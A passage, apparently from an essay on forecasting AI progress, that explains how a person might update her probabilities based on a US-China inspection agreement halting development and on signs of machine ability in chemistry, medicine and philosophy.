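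She needs similar commitments for the other factors. A binding agreement between the United States and China, with inspectors in the data centers and no end date, should sharply reduce her probability that development continues without a halt. For the ability factor, she could watch whether an independent laboratory repeats the carbon-building experiments with far fewer errors, whether a treatment lowers the death rates of old animals to those of young ones, and whether specialists from opposing sides accept a machine's answer to even one long-running philosophical dispute. Good results in medicine and chemistry but none in philosophy should raise her estimate for two feats much more than her estimate for all three.
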